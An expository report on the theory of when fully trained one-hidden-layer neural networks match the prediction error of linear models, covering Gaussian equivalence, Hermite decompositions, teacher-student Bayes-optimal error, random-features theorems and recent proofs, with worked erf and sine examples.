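# When Fully Trained Shallow Neural Networks Stop Behaving Like Linear Models

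## What it means for a network to behave like a linear model

A neural network is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs come close to the known answers in a set of examples. A shallow network has a single hidden layer of units between input and output, and with enough units it can approximate practically any continuous function. A linear model multiplies each input number by a coefficient and adds up the results. Theorists have found conditions under which the two predict equally well, even though the network is nonlinear and training adjusts all its weights. Statisticians can often write down a formula for the linear model's error, but usually not for the network's. Under these conditions the same formula gives both errors, and the network's nonlinearity does not improve its accuracy.

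### The network and its weights

Let the input x be a list of d numbers. A shallow network with k hidden units computes

f(x) = aᵀφ(Wx/√d)/√k.

Here W is a matrix with k rows and d columns, one row for each hidden unit. Each unit multiplies the entries of x by the entries of its row, sums the products and passes the sum through the activation function φ. Common choices for φ are tanh, an S-shaped curve, and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The vector a holds k output weights that combine the units into one number. A sum of d independent random terms of size one typically has size √d, so the factor 1/√d keeps the signal that reaches each unit equally strong whatever the value of d. The factor 1/√k also affects how the network learns. With 1/k in its place, even an infinitely wide network adapts its first layer to the task, as Barbier, Camilli and colleagues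 (2025) point out in *Statistical physics of deep learning*.

The matrix W contains kd weights and the vector a contains k, so the network has kd + k in all. The running example uses d = k = 1,000, which gives 1,001,000 weights, all but 1,000 of them in the first layer.

The network is trained on n examples, each pairing an input x with a label y. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) describes the usual method for networks of this kind, which is to minimise the average squared difference between f(x) and y over the examples. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces this average fastest. The trained network is judged by its test error, the expected squared difference on a new example.

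If W keeps its random starting values and only a is trained, the network is a random features model. Training it is ordinary linear regression on the outputs of the hidden units, with 1,000 trainable weights in the running example. If W is trained too, the problem is no longer a linear regression, and the hidden units can adapt to the target, which theorists call feature learning. Camilli, Tieplova and Barbier (2023), in *Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning*, regard the two settings as fundamentally different, and their results cover the one in which all weights are trained.

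### Three uses of the word "linear"

In this report, the "linear picture" is the claim that a trained network has the same prediction error as some linear model. This claim is vague unless we specify the kind of linear model, and the literature uses "linear" in three ways that are easy to confuse.

A model can be linear in its input. The standard case is the generalised linear model, whose output depends on x only through one weighted sum, possibly with noise and a final nonlinearity:

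y = g(ρvᵀx/√d + √ε ξ) + √Δ Z.

The vector v holds d weights, ξ and Z are fresh Gaussian noise for every example, and g is a fixed function. The constants ρ and ε set the strengths of the signal and the inner noise. They come from Gaussian equivalence, a method for replacing a nonlinear layer with a linear one plus noise. In the running example, v has 1,000 entries, about a thousandth as many as the network has weights. Apart from noise, the output does not change when x moves in any direction perpendicular to v, so no generalised linear model can represent the product of two inputs.

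A model can instead be linear in its weights and as curved as one likes in its input. The polynomial b₀ + b₁x + b₂x² is an example that most people have met: doubling all the coefficients doubles the output, although the graph is a parabola. The random features model belongs here. So does the tangent model, the first-order expansion of a network around its starting weights θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f(x; θ₀)⟩.

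For a shallow network the gradient has two groups of entries. Leaving out scaling factors, the entry for the output weight aᵢ of unit i is φ(wᵢ·x), and the entries for wᵢ, the unit's row of W, are aᵢφ′(wᵢ·x)x. Both are nonlinear in x. The tangent model multiplies each entry by the change in the corresponding weight, so it has as many adjustable coefficients as the network, about a million in the example. In *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) remark that "linear" in such work means linearly parameterised, so the features can be highly nonlinear. In lazy training, the weights barely move and the network stays close to its tangent model. Misiakiewicz and Montanari stress that the two functions nearly agree even at a random test point.

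The remaining use of the phrase concerns only the error. A network trained on one dataset has the same average error on fresh examples as a generalised linear model trained on another. The two models may still give different answers for the same x, and the network's weights may have moved far from their starting point.

These claims do not imply one another. With enough data, a tangent model can fit a quadratic target, which a generalised linear model in general cannot. Several groups have also studied networks that, when trained on scarce data, adapt their first layer to some degree but perform no better than a well-tuned linear method. So a network can perform like a linear model even if its training was not lazy.

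### Teacher, student and the best possible error

To produce a dataset tailored to a model, theorists use a teacher, a network with random weights that labels random inputs. In the simplest version, the entries of the input vectors and the teacher's weights are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and each label is the teacher's output plus Gaussian noise of variance Δ. The student is a second network that sees the n inputs and their labels and has to predict the labels of new inputs. In the matched setting, the student has the teacher's architecture, and its training uses the correct noise level and weight distribution, so only the values of the teacher's weights are unknown.

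The best student in this setting does not settle on a single set of weights. Bayes' rule starts from the distribution that produced the teacher and raises or lowers the probability of every possible set of weights according to how well it explains the labels. The prediction for a new input is the average over all of them. The resulting error,

E(Y_new − E[Y_new | data, X_new])²,

is the Bayes-optimal error, averaged over teachers, datasets and test inputs. No method can go below it, because the conditional mean is the guess that minimises the expected squared error given what the data reveal. That holds for gradient descent too, which returns one set of weights where the Bayesian student averages over many.

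When the label is a teacher network's output plus noise of variance Δ, the best guess without any data is zero, because the output weights are as likely to be negative as positive. The error of that guess is about E[φ(z)²] + Δ for a standard Gaussian z, which is 1/2 + Δ for ReLU. With unlimited data, the error falls to Δ. The disagreements are about how fast it falls between these two values as the amount of data grows.

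Similarly, a generalised linear model acts as a teacher that produces its own labels, a matched student learns from them, and the student's Bayes-optimal error is compared with the one for the network. Camilli, Tieplova and Barbier prove an equality of this type, but warn that it does not imply that a network trained on the linear teacher's data would reach the optimal error, or that a linear model trained on the network's data would. Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025) repeat the point for networks with many layers in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*. In *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023) calculated the error of ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, on labels from a random network. They found that it reaches the Bayes-optimal error when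 n, d and k are in fixed proportion and the penalty is well chosen. If their calculation is right, a linear method trained on the network's data can be optimal in this setting, but the calculation uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics.

If the best possible student does no better than a linear model, then no training procedure could have extracted more from those samples. This analysis requires a rather special target, a teacher network with random weights. Barbier and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that networks can approximate very general functions, so studying how a network is learned tells us something about learning in general. That is a fair defense of the class of functions. But a teacher with random weights is a typical member of that class, with no preferred direction and no structure to discover, and there is little reason to think that the targets people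 care about are typical in that sense.

### Hermite coefficients

How much of a network is linear to begin with depends on its activation function, and the Hermite coefficients measure it. When the inputs are standard Gaussian, the sum that reaches a hidden unit is close to a standard Gaussian number z. The Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on are uncorrelated with one another for such a z, and an activation function splits into them:

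φ(z) = μ₀ + μ₁z + (μ₂/2)(z² − 1) + (μ₃/6)(z³ − 3z) + …

Each coefficient μ_ℓ is the average of φ(z) times the ℓ-th polynomial. Because the pieces are uncorrelated, their sizes add up without cross terms:

E[φ(z)²] = μ₀² + μ₁² + μ₂²/2 + μ₃²/6 + …

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, tabulate the values for two common activations. For ReLU, μ₁ is 1/2, μ₀ and μ₂ are both 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, μ₃ is zero, and the whole sum is 1/2. Excluding the constant, the linear piece accounts for about 73% of the variance of a ReLU unit, the quadratic piece 23%, and the higher pieces 3%. For ELU, a relative of ReLU that bends smoothly for negative inputs, the linear piece accounts for about 94% of the variance. For an odd function such as tanh, μ₀ and μ₂ are zero, so the first nonlinear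 piece is cubic.

The whole network splits the same way a single unit does. If μ₀ is zero, f(x) is the sum of a linear part, a quadratic part and higher-order parts. The linear part depends on the weights only through the vector Wᵀa/√k, which has d entries. The quadratic part depends on them through the symmetric d × d matrix Wᵀdiag(a)W/√k. In the running example, the vector has 1,000 entries and the matrix has 500,500 distinct entries. The cubic part would need an array with some 167 million distinct entries, although all of these are functions of the same million weights.

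### How many samples count as few

These counts suggest why the number of samples matters so much. A thousand examples are enough to learn something about 1,000 unknown numbers, but they reveal almost nothing about half a million. For the network with d = k = 1,000, three dataset sizes are useful reference points.

| Samples n | Power of d | Weights per sample | Samples per entry of the quadratic part |
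|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | d | about 1,000 | 0.002 |
| 31,600 | d^1.5 | about 32 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | d² | about 1 | 2 |

The top row is in the proportional regime, where n, d and k grow together at fixed ratios, so the number of weights grows faster than the number of samples. The bottom row is in the quadratic regime, where n grows like d² and k stays proportional to d, so the numbers of samples and weights remain comparable. Barbier and colleagues argue that the quadratic regime is closer to current practice, because the most efficient way to train a large language model increases the number of weights and the number of words in equal proportion. The comparison is loose, since words in a text are far from independent examples. The middle row marks the limit of a proof rather than a separate regime. The 2025 proof by Camilli and colleagues covers datasets that grow more slowly than d^1.5.

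These statements all describe growth rates as d goes to infinity, so 31,600 is not a sharp cutoff. A dataset of 5,000 or 10,000 examples also counts as proportional to d, with a larger constant, and the theory is an approximation at any finite size.

The width matters as much as the input dimension. With d = 1,000 and only three hidden units, the network has 3,003 weights, so there are as many examples as weights once n reaches a few thousand, even though n is still only proportional to d. Theorists have studied such narrow networks, or committee machines, since the 1990s. Camilli, Tieplova and Barbier expect no linear equivalence for them, because two or more hidden units can represent relations that a linear classifier cannot. When the width k grows far beyond n, a Bayesian network with the usual scaling becomes a kernel method, a linear regression on features that the data do not change.

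Researchers had successfully used Gaussian equivalences for networks with a frozen first layer, but in 2023 Camilli, Tieplova and Barbier noted that it was uncertain how far these equivalences apply when training adjusts all the weights. Networks do not always behave like linear models, so the equivalences must fail at some scaling of the number of samples with the number of weights, somewhere between scarce and plentiful data.

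However, the number of samples and weights does not fully determine whether a network behaves like a linear model. The structure of the target also matters. When x has 1,000 dimensions, a target that depends on only two directions of x takes about 2,000 numbers to specify those directions, whatever the width of the network learning it, while a random teacher of width 1,000 has a million first-layer weights. Training matters too, because gradient descent differs from the Bayesian student, and how far it moves the first layer depends on the size of the initial weights and the step size.

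## How a nonlinear layer becomes a linear one plus noise

The linear picture comes from Gaussian equivalence, which replaces a nonlinear layer with a linear one plus independent Gaussian noise. When the input dimension is high and the samples are few, this replacement barely changes the training and test errors. A network with fixed weights always returns the same output for the same input, so the noise isn't real. But a student with too few samples to learn the nonlinear part does no better than if that part were random noise in its labels.

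### The linear part and the remainder

Let z again be the nearly Gaussian sum that reaches a hidden unit. The line ρz that best approximates φ(z) minimises E(φ(z) − ρz)². Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ = E zφ(z), which is the first Hermite coefficient μ₁. Integration by parts turns this into

ρ = E φ′(z),

the average slope of the activation function. The remainder φ(z) − ρz is uncorrelated with z. If φ averages to zero, the variance of the remainder is therefore

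ε = E φ(z)² − ρ².

With v = Wᵀa/√k, the same split for the whole network is

f(x) = ρvᵀx/√d + R(x),

where R(x) collects the remainders of all k units. If the weights are independent standard Gaussian numbers, each entry of v has variance 1 and R(x) has variance close to ε. This split is exact. The approximation comes in the next step, which replaces R(x) with √ε ξ, where ξ is a new Gaussian number for every input. With label noise of variance Δ added, the result is the generalised linear model, with the identity as its final function g.

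### Why the remainder resembles noise

A function usually takes related values at different inputs, whereas fresh noise takes unrelated ones. Replacing R(x) with noise is therefore plausible only if R(x) and R(x′) are almost uncorrelated for two different inputs. They are in high dimension, because two random inputs are nearly orthogonal. Their overlap r = xᵀx′/d is an average of d products that are as often positive as negative, so its typical size is 1/√d. For d = 1,000 this is about 0.03, so the angle between the inputs is typically within about two degrees of 90°.

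For random weights, the sums that a unit receives at the two inputs are Gaussian numbers with correlation r. Hermite polynomials of different degrees remain uncorrelated for such a pair, and two polynomials of the same degree ℓ have correlation r^ℓ. Averaging over the weights, with μ₀ = 0, gives

E[f(x)f(x′)] = μ₁²r + μ₂²r²/2 + μ₃²r³/6 + …

At r = 0.03 the linear pieces at the two inputs have a correlation of 0.03, the quadratic pieces about 0.001, and the cubic pieces about 0.00003.

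### How weak correlations add up

The linear pieces have a correlation of only 0.03, but a student can still learn the linear part by combining many examples, so weak correlation alone does not make a piece noise. For the piece of degree ℓ, one training example explains a fraction of roughly r^(2ℓ), or 1/d^ℓ, of the variance at a new input, so n examples explain about n/d^ℓ, up to a constant. The linear part therefore becomes learnable when n is of order d, and the quadratic part when n is of order d².

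For the quadratic part, the constant is 2, ignoring a negligible common offset. With d = 1,000, the estimate 2n/d² is 0.2% for 1,000 samples and about 6% for 31,600. For a million samples it is 200%, which is impossible. The estimate fails there because the student has enough data to learn the quadratic part outright, so treating that part as noise no longer works.

Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore (2024), in *Random features and polynomial rules*, worked out this progression for a frozen first layer. They used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and compared its predictions with simulations averaged over 50 runs. In one example the inputs had dimension d = 30, the network had 10,000 hidden units, and the target was the sign of a random polynomial with equal linear and quadratic parts. As the number of samples n grew, the test error fell in two steps, one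 at n of order d and one at n of order d². It then rose to a peak where n was close to the number of hidden units. When there are many more samples than hidden units, a frozen layer whose width is proportional to d can fit only a linear function.

For a network that trains its first layer, the same count overestimates how many samples it takes before the remainder stops behaving like noise. The remainder of an odd activation function starts with the cubic piece, so the count suggests a threshold of order d³. But the count considers only pairs of inputs and one piece at a time, while the same kd weights produce every piece. A student that recovers the weights also recovers the cubic piece, and a million samples might be enough to recover a million weights. Small correlations between pairs are therefore not enough to show that the remainder acts as noise in a fully trained network, and the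 theorem about fully trained networks needs a different argument.

### Two odd activation functions

Under the linear description, how much a network can learn depends on how ρ² compares with ε, and this amount can vary widely between two odd activation functions.

The first is erf(x/√2), an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that resembles tanh. For a standard Gaussian z, φ(z) is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so E φ(z)² = 1/3. The average slope of φ is ρ = 1/√π, so ρ² = 1/π ≈ 0.318 and the noise variance is ε = 1/3 − 1/π ≈ 0.015.

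The second example is φ(x) = sin(2x). Its slope is 2cos(2x), and since E cos(2z) = e⁻², the average slope is ρ = 2e⁻² ≈ 0.271. This average is small because the slope, though often steep, keeps changing sign, and its positive and negative values mostly cancel. The linear part therefore contributes ρ² ≈ 0.073 to E φ(z)² = (1 − e⁻⁸)/2 ≈ 0.500, which leaves a noise variance of ε ≈ 0.427.

In the linear picture, the student only has to estimate v. For Gaussian inputs and n = αd samples, the standard theory of linear regression gives the best possible test error as

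ρ²m + ε + Δ, where m = 1/(1 + αρ²/(ε + Δ + ρ²m)).

Here m is the fraction of the variance of v that the student has not yet learned. It starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as α grows. The table gives the resulting errors for d = 1,000 when the labels contain almost no noise of their own.

| Samples n | Error, erf(x/√2) | Error, sin(2x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.077 | 0.490 |
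| 5,000 | 0.019 | 0.468 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.455 |
| Floor (α → ∞) | 0.015 | 0.427 |

The student of the erf network can learn about 95% of what there is to learn, missing only the slight flattening at the ends of the curve. The student of the sine network can learn only about 15%. Even though it is given the activation function, sin(2x), and nearly exact labels, it cannot learn the oscillation as long as n is only proportional to d.

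The sine network is therefore a better test of the theory than the erf network. For the erf network, a linear model comes within 0.015 of a perfect prediction, so a simulation that agrees with the linear model gives little evidence of whether the student can learn curvature. For the sine network, a student that learned any substantial part of the curvature would have an error visibly below 0.427.

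### What theorists have proved for a frozen first layer

In a random features model, the k outputs of the hidden layer serve as the regressors. Gaussian equivalence replaces this list of outputs, φ(Wx/√d), with

μ₀1 + ρWx/√d + √ε ζ.

Here 1 is a vector of ones, ζ contains k new independent Gaussian numbers for each input, and ε is now E φ(z)² − μ₀² − ρ². The argument swaps the roles of inputs and weights. Two random rows of W are nearly orthogonal, so the remainders of two hidden units are nearly uncorrelated over random inputs. The target is unchanged, and the noise is in the regressors rather than the labels.

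For ridge regression, Mei and Montanari (2019) proved this in *The generalization error of random features regression*. They assume that n, d and k grow in fixed proportion, that the inputs and the rows of W are uniform on a sphere, and that the penalty is fixed and positive. The activation function may grow at most exponentially, and μ₀, ρ and ε must all be nonzero. The target is a linear function, or a linear function plus a random nonlinear one. They showed that the test error converges in probability to an explicit formula, so for large d the error on a single random dataset is almost certainly close to the limit. The formula depends on the nonlinear part of the target only through its size. They also constructed a model with Gaussian regressors that has the same limiting error.

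Ridge regression is unusually easy to analyse because it has a closed-form solution. For most other losses, the trained weights are defined only as the solution of an optimisation problem. Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2021) took one step towards analysing these cases in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, where they proved a central limit theorem. If a small number of bounded weight vectors are fixed in advance, the weighted sums of the hidden outputs are jointly close to Gaussian, and for random W the gap shrinks like 1/√k. This needs no further condition if the activation function is odd. Otherwise the weights must nearly cancel when summed, because the length of the input shifts the quadratic remainders of all units together.

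Trained weights, however, depend on the same samples that appear in the sums. Goldt and colleagues conjectured that the equivalence still holds despite this dependence. They tested it on inputs from image generators pre-trained on standard datasets of small photographs, and their predictions matched the simulations.

Hu and Lu (2020) proved the equivalence for trained output weights in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*. They assumed

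- Gaussian inputs and a Gaussian W, with n, d and k in fixed proportion;
- labels that depend on a single projection of the input;
- a smooth convex loss with a strongly convex penalty;
- an odd activation function with bounded first, second and third derivatives.

Under these conditions, the training error of the nonlinear model converges in probability to a number if and only if the training error of the linear Gaussian model converges to the same number. The test errors also share a limit if the optimal value of a slightly modified training problem converges and its limit is differentiable.

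The proof starts from the nonlinear model and swaps the training examples, one at a time, for their linear-plus-noise versions. To bound the effect of one swap, Hu and Lu compared both versions with the solution obtained without that example. This solution is independent of the example, so a central limit theorem for fixed weights applies to it. Each swap changes the result by at most about k^(−3/2), apart from logarithmic factors, and there are only about k swaps, so the total change is at most about 1/√k. As in the heuristic argument, the total is small only if there are not too many of these tiny changes.

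A bound of this size, with its logarithmic factors, guarantees little for a network of ordinary size, but simulations suggest that the two models agree at much smaller sizes. With d = 200 and n = 600, their errors were very close, both for regression with ReLU units and for classification with tanh units. The theorem does not apply to ReLU, which is not an odd function, but Hu and Lu regarded the restriction to odd functions as a limitation of their proof and expected the result to hold more generally.

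Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, removed the need for a convex loss. Their central notion is the domain of Gaussianity, the set of weight vectors for which the weighted sum of the features is approximately Gaussian. For random features, this set contains the vectors of bounded length in which no hidden unit's weight stays large as k grows. If the optimisation is restricted to these vectors, the minimum training error is asymptotically the same for the true features and for Gaussian features with the same covariance.

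One of their counterexamples shows what goes wrong outside this domain. Let each input coordinate be +1 or −1 at random, and let the loss be zero exactly when the weighted sum of the coordinates is +1 or −1. A weight vector that selects a single coordinate then has zero loss on every example. With Gaussian coordinates and enough samples, no weight vector comes close to that. The means and covariances are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the distribution in the direction the optimisation selects.

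Two solutions with almost the same training error can have very different test errors, so Saeed and Montanari required additional conditions for their test error result. One sufficient set is a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty, together with errors that converge in the Gaussian model. Another requires every solution with nearly minimal training error in the Gaussian model to have nearly the same test error. In their simulation with a non-convex loss and only 200 samples, the training and test errors of the two models agreed closely.

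### Where Gaussian equivalence fails

These theorems for random features all concern the proportional regime. When n and k are both of order d², the quadratic part no longer acts as noise, so a richer Gaussian model is needed. It treats each of the d(d+1)/2 quadratic polynomials of the input as an independent Gaussian number, and only the cubic and higher parts as noise. This model is still Gaussian, but it no longer describes a function linear in x. Wen, Hu and colleagues showed in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (December 2025) that even this richer model can predict the wrong error for a frozen random first layer.

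It fails when the target depends on a few projections of the input. Suppose that the label is (t² − 1)/√2, where t = uᵀx is the projection onto a single direction u. A model trained on such data produces an output of the form

α(t² − 1)/√2 + Gaussian noise,

where α measures how much of the target it has learned. The first term has the skewed shape of a chi-squared variable, and it keeps that shape however large d becomes. The Gaussian model replaces it with a symmetric bell curve of the same variance. A random quadratic target behaves differently, because it is a sum of very many small contributions, and the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian anyway.

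The problem does not arise in the proportional regime, where the theorem of Hu and Lu covers exactly such targets, with labels that depend on a single projection. The reason is the network's width. A unit with a random weight vector w of length one responds to t² with strength (wᵀu)², which is about 1/d. When output weights of bounded total size combine k units, the total response is at most about √k/d. This bound vanishes as d grows if k is proportional to d, but not if k is proportional to d².

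Whether the skewed term affects the predicted error depends on the loss. The average squared error depends only on means and covariances, which the Gaussian model matches by construction. Wen and colleagues found that the model's predictions are correct when both training and testing use the squared error. If either uses another loss, such as the fraction of misclassified examples, the shape of the distribution matters and the prediction is wrong.

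Their repair, the conditional Gaussian equivalent model, leaves the few important projections alone and replaces only the rest with Gaussian numbers. For a target that depends on one direction u, and with weight vectors w of length one, the feature of each hidden unit becomes

μ₀ + μ₁(wᵀu)t + (μ₂/2)(wᵀu)²(t² − 1) + Gaussian part,

where the Gaussian part is independent of t. The only non-Gaussian term is the one in t² − 1. For a target with s relevant directions there are s(s+1)/2 such terms, a number that does not grow with d, so the standard tools for Gaussian models still apply. A month earlier, Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) had used a related form of conditioning in *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, which studies random features trained on the values and the gradients of a target. They worked in the proportional regime and conditioned on how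 well the observed gradient directions line up with the direction that matters to the target. Their equivalence rests partly on numerical evidence and their error formulas on the replica method, but the predictions matched 1,000 simulated runs at d = 100.

Wen and colleagues proved that random features and the conditional model have the same asymptotic training error and, under further conditions, the same test error, again in probability. The assumptions are restrictive. The activation function must be a polynomial, its linear coefficient μ₁ must shrink slowly as d grows, and μ₂ must not vanish. The requirement on μ₂ excludes every odd function, including the erf and sine examples.

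Wen and colleagues also ran simulations that go beyond these assumptions. In one, a network with frozen ReLU features, 50 input dimensions and 1,250 samples learned two targets. The first was a polynomial of a single projection. The second had quadratic and cubic parts of the same size as the first's, but spread over random combinations of all the coordinates. The Gaussian model makes the same predictions for both targets. These were accurate for the random polynomial under every combination of losses tested, but for the single projection only when both losses were quadratic. The conditional model was accurate in all of these cases. In a second experiment, with 1,125 samples and binary labels, they measured how wide the frozen layer must be before some choice of output weights classifies every training example correctly. The conditional model predicted this threshold correctly, but the Gaussian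 model did not.

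## The proof that scarce data reduces a trained network to a linear model

In a random features model, only the output weights depend on the training data, and the proofs of Gaussian equivalence already had to handle that dependence. When training also adjusts the first layer, every weight depends on the data, about a million weights in the running example. In 2023, Cui and colleagues conjectured that the equivalence still holds for the best possible student, provided that n, d and k grow in proportion. Later that year, Camilli and colleagues proved it for shallow networks whose width is much larger than the number of samples. Their 2025 theorem covers the proportional case and any number of layers.

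### The conjecture

The Bayesian student's posterior is its distribution over weights after seeing the data. By Bayes' rule, weights drawn from the posterior have the same distribution as the teacher's weights given those data, a fact physicists call the Nishimori identity. Averaged over datasets, a drawn matrix W is therefore a Gaussian random matrix like the teacher's, however many examples the student saw. Since a fresh test input is also independent of W, a single draw behaves like an untrained random network on new inputs, and existing Gaussian equivalence results apply to it.

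The error, however, depends on how a draw relates to the teacher. If some row of the student's W lay close to a row of the teacher's, their nonlinear remainders would be correlated, and the student would have learned some of the curvature. Cui and colleagues conjectured that in the proportional regime the overlap between any student row and any teacher row is at most of order 1/√d, roughly the overlap of two unrelated random rows. They based this on earlier results for narrow networks, which suggest that rows start to align with the teacher's only when n/d is larger than about k. In the proportional regime, n/d stays fixed while k grows.

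If the conjecture holds, the student's output and the teacher's output at a new input are jointly Gaussian, and their covariance comes only from their linear parts. The same is true of a noisy linear model and its own student. The network teacher

y = g(aᵀφ(Wx/√d)/√k) + √Δ Z

therefore has the same Bayes-optimal error as the generalised linear teacher

y = g(ρvᵀx/√d + √ε ξ) + √Δ Z, with ρ and ε as before.

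When g is the identity, the replica calculation gives the formula ρ²m + ε + Δ. The errors above for the erf and sine networks come from this formula.

Cui and colleagues checked the formula by simulating the Bayesian student with a sampler that draws sets of weights from the posterior. They used d = k = 1,000 and a ReLU activation shifted to have mean zero. They let the sampler settle for 15,000 steps, then averaged over 15,000 more, for 20 random teachers. The errors agreed well with the prediction. Because ReLU is not odd, this agreement is also some evidence for a case that neither theorem covers.

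### Ridge regression and kernels compared with the optimum

The conjecture is about an ideal student that nobody would train in practice. Cui and colleagues also asked how well ordinary methods do on the network's own data. Ridge regression minimises

Σ(y − wᵀx/√d)² + λ‖w‖²,

and for a teacher with g equal to the identity they found the best penalty to be

λ* = (ε + Δ)/ρ²,

the ratio of noise to signal in the equivalent linear model. Without label noise this is about 0.05 for the erf network and 5.8 for the sine network. In simulations with d = 500, teachers of width 700 and the activation tanh(2x), ridge regression with this penalty fell on the Bayes-optimal curve for both one and two hidden layers, as their formula predicts.

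Kernel regression also reaches the optimum. The nonlinear part of a kernel already acts like a ridge penalty, so the explicit penalty only has to make up the difference between that and the optimal penalty. If the kernel comes from the teacher's own activation function and the labels have no noise, the best explicit penalty is zero. If the kernel is more nonlinear than the teacher, the best explicit penalty is negative, about −0.24 in one simulated case.

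Random features of finite width do worse than the optimum, even with a tuned penalty, because the target is effectively linear in x and a random first layer distorts the space in which it is linear. The gap closes only when the random layer is much wider than d. Cui and colleagues also used gradient descent to train all the weights of a network of width 1,500, about twice the teacher's width. It did not beat the linear optimum, as the theory requires. On classification, where the label is the sign of the teacher's output, linear methods come extremely close to the optimum but do not match it exactly. For a teacher with two hidden layers, logistic regression fell short of the optimum by about 10⁻⁴ and ridge classification by about 10⁻³.

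A short argument for ridge regression does not need the replica method. Ridge regression predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the inputs. Its squared error, averaged over teachers, therefore depends on the teacher only through the averages E[f(x)f(x′)]. For an odd activation function and two different inputs with overlap r, these averages differ from the linear model's ρ²r only by cubic and higher terms in r, and the variances at a single input are equal. The cubic term is of order d^(−1.5), which is too small to matter when n is proportional to d. Ridge regression therefore has the same average error on the network's data as on the linear model's data, where it is optimal by textbook Bayesian statistics because the linear model's weights and noise are both Gaussian.

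The network's optimal error therefore cannot be higher than the linear model's. The hard part is to show that it is also no lower, even for a student that is given the architecture and can adjust a million weights.

### The 2023 theorem

Camilli and colleagues compared the two models through mutual information, which measures how much the data reveal about the teacher's weights. Up to a term that is easy to compute, the information per example is minus the free entropy, the average of

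(1/n) log 𝒵,

where 𝒵 is the normalising constant in Bayes' rule. The free entropies of the network and the linear model differ by at most a constant times

√[(1 + n/d)(n/k + n/d^1.5 + 1/√d)].

If this expression goes to zero, the information per example becomes the same in both models, and Camilli and colleagues proved that the Bayes-optimal errors then become the same too.

The n/k term is the restrictive one because it vanishes only if the network's width is much larger than the number of samples. This excludes the conjecture's proportional regime, where n/k is fixed, and Camilli and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether their equivalence held there. Once n exceeds d, the factor 1 + n/d also matters, and the whole expression vanishes only if n ≪ d^1.25 and n² ≪ dk. Their remark that n could grow almost as fast as d^1.5 is true only of the second factor.

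A shallow Bayesian network with k ≫ n is already close to a kernel method, and a kernel method with n proportional to d learns only a linear function. The 2023 result is therefore less surprising than the conjecture, although Camilli and colleagues believed it was the first rigorous result of its kind for a fully trained network.

### The 2025 theorem

In 2025 Camilli and colleagues replaced the bound with a constant times

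(1 + √(n/d) + n/d)/√d,

where d now stands for the smallest layer size, which for a shallow network is the smaller of the input dimension and the width. There is no term n/k any more. With n, d and k in fixed proportion, the bound shrinks like 1/√d, and this proves the conjecture for odd activation functions and uncorrelated Gaussian inputs. The bound also vanishes somewhat beyond the proportional regime, as long as n grows more slowly than d^1.5.

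The table evaluates both expressions for the running example, d = k = 1,000, with the unknown constants left out.

| Samples n | 2023 expression | 2025 expression |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 0.45 |
| 31,600 | 33 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | 33 |

A label with noise variance Δ can carry at most ½ ln(1 + E φ(z)²/Δ) nats of information, which is about 0.9 for the sine network with Δ = 0.1. An entry near 1 or above is therefore uninformative even if the constant is 1. Camilli and colleagues did not compute the constants, which depend on the derivatives of the activation function, among other things. If the constant were 10, the bound would be uninformative for the running example even at 1,000 samples. Halving the bound at fixed ratios requires making the network four times as large in every dimension.

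The theorem also gives no rate for the error itself. Its bound is on the information per example, and the errors are proved equal only in the limit. Roughly, one more example is informative when the student is still unsure of its label, so the error is determined by how fast the information grows with n. Two curves can be close and still have different slopes, so a finite-size bound on the information does not directly give one on the error. For a network of ordinary size, the evidence that the linear model's error is accurate therefore comes from simulations like those of Cui and colleagues.

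The theorem removes one layer at a time. Let σ₀ = 1, and for each layer ℓ let

σ_ℓ = E φ(z√σ_{ℓ−1})², ρ_ℓ = E φ′(z√σ_{ℓ−1}), ε_ℓ = σ_ℓ − σ_{ℓ−1}ρ_ℓ².

Replacing the last hidden layer multiplies the signal by ρ_ℓ and adds noise of variance ε_ℓ. Repeating this leaves a generalised linear model whose signal strength is the product of all the ρ_ℓ. Each layer's noise passes through the layers above it, whose ρ² values scale down its variance. With the sine activation, the linear part accounts for 15% of the output's variance for one hidden layer and about 8% for two. With the erf activation, the share falls only from 95% to 94%. In this regime, depth makes the target harder to learn and does not help the student.

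### How the proof works

The proof connects the two models by a continuous path. For t between 0 and 1, let a teacher produce labels from the signal

S_t(x) = √(1 − t) · aᵀφ(Wx/√d)/√k + √t · ρvᵀx/√d + √(tε) ξ,

where v is a new Gaussian vector, independent of a and W. At t = 0 this is the network, and at t = 1 it is the linear model. In between it is a mixture with nearly the same total variance, and at every t a matched student learns from the labels. If the free entropy changes at a rate of at most δ along the whole path, then its values at the two ends differ by at most δ.

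The rate of change is a sum of several terms. One comes from the student's side and is exactly zero, because the Nishimori identity allows the student's weights in it to be exchanged for the teacher's, where the log-likelihood has an average slope of zero. The remaining terms come from the labels, which change with t. As t increases, ρvᵀx/√d gradually replaces the linear part of the network, and the noise √ε ξ gradually replaces the nonlinear remainder. Each replacement has the same variance as the part it replaces, so the remaining terms should nearly cancel. Most of the proof is spent bounding what is left.

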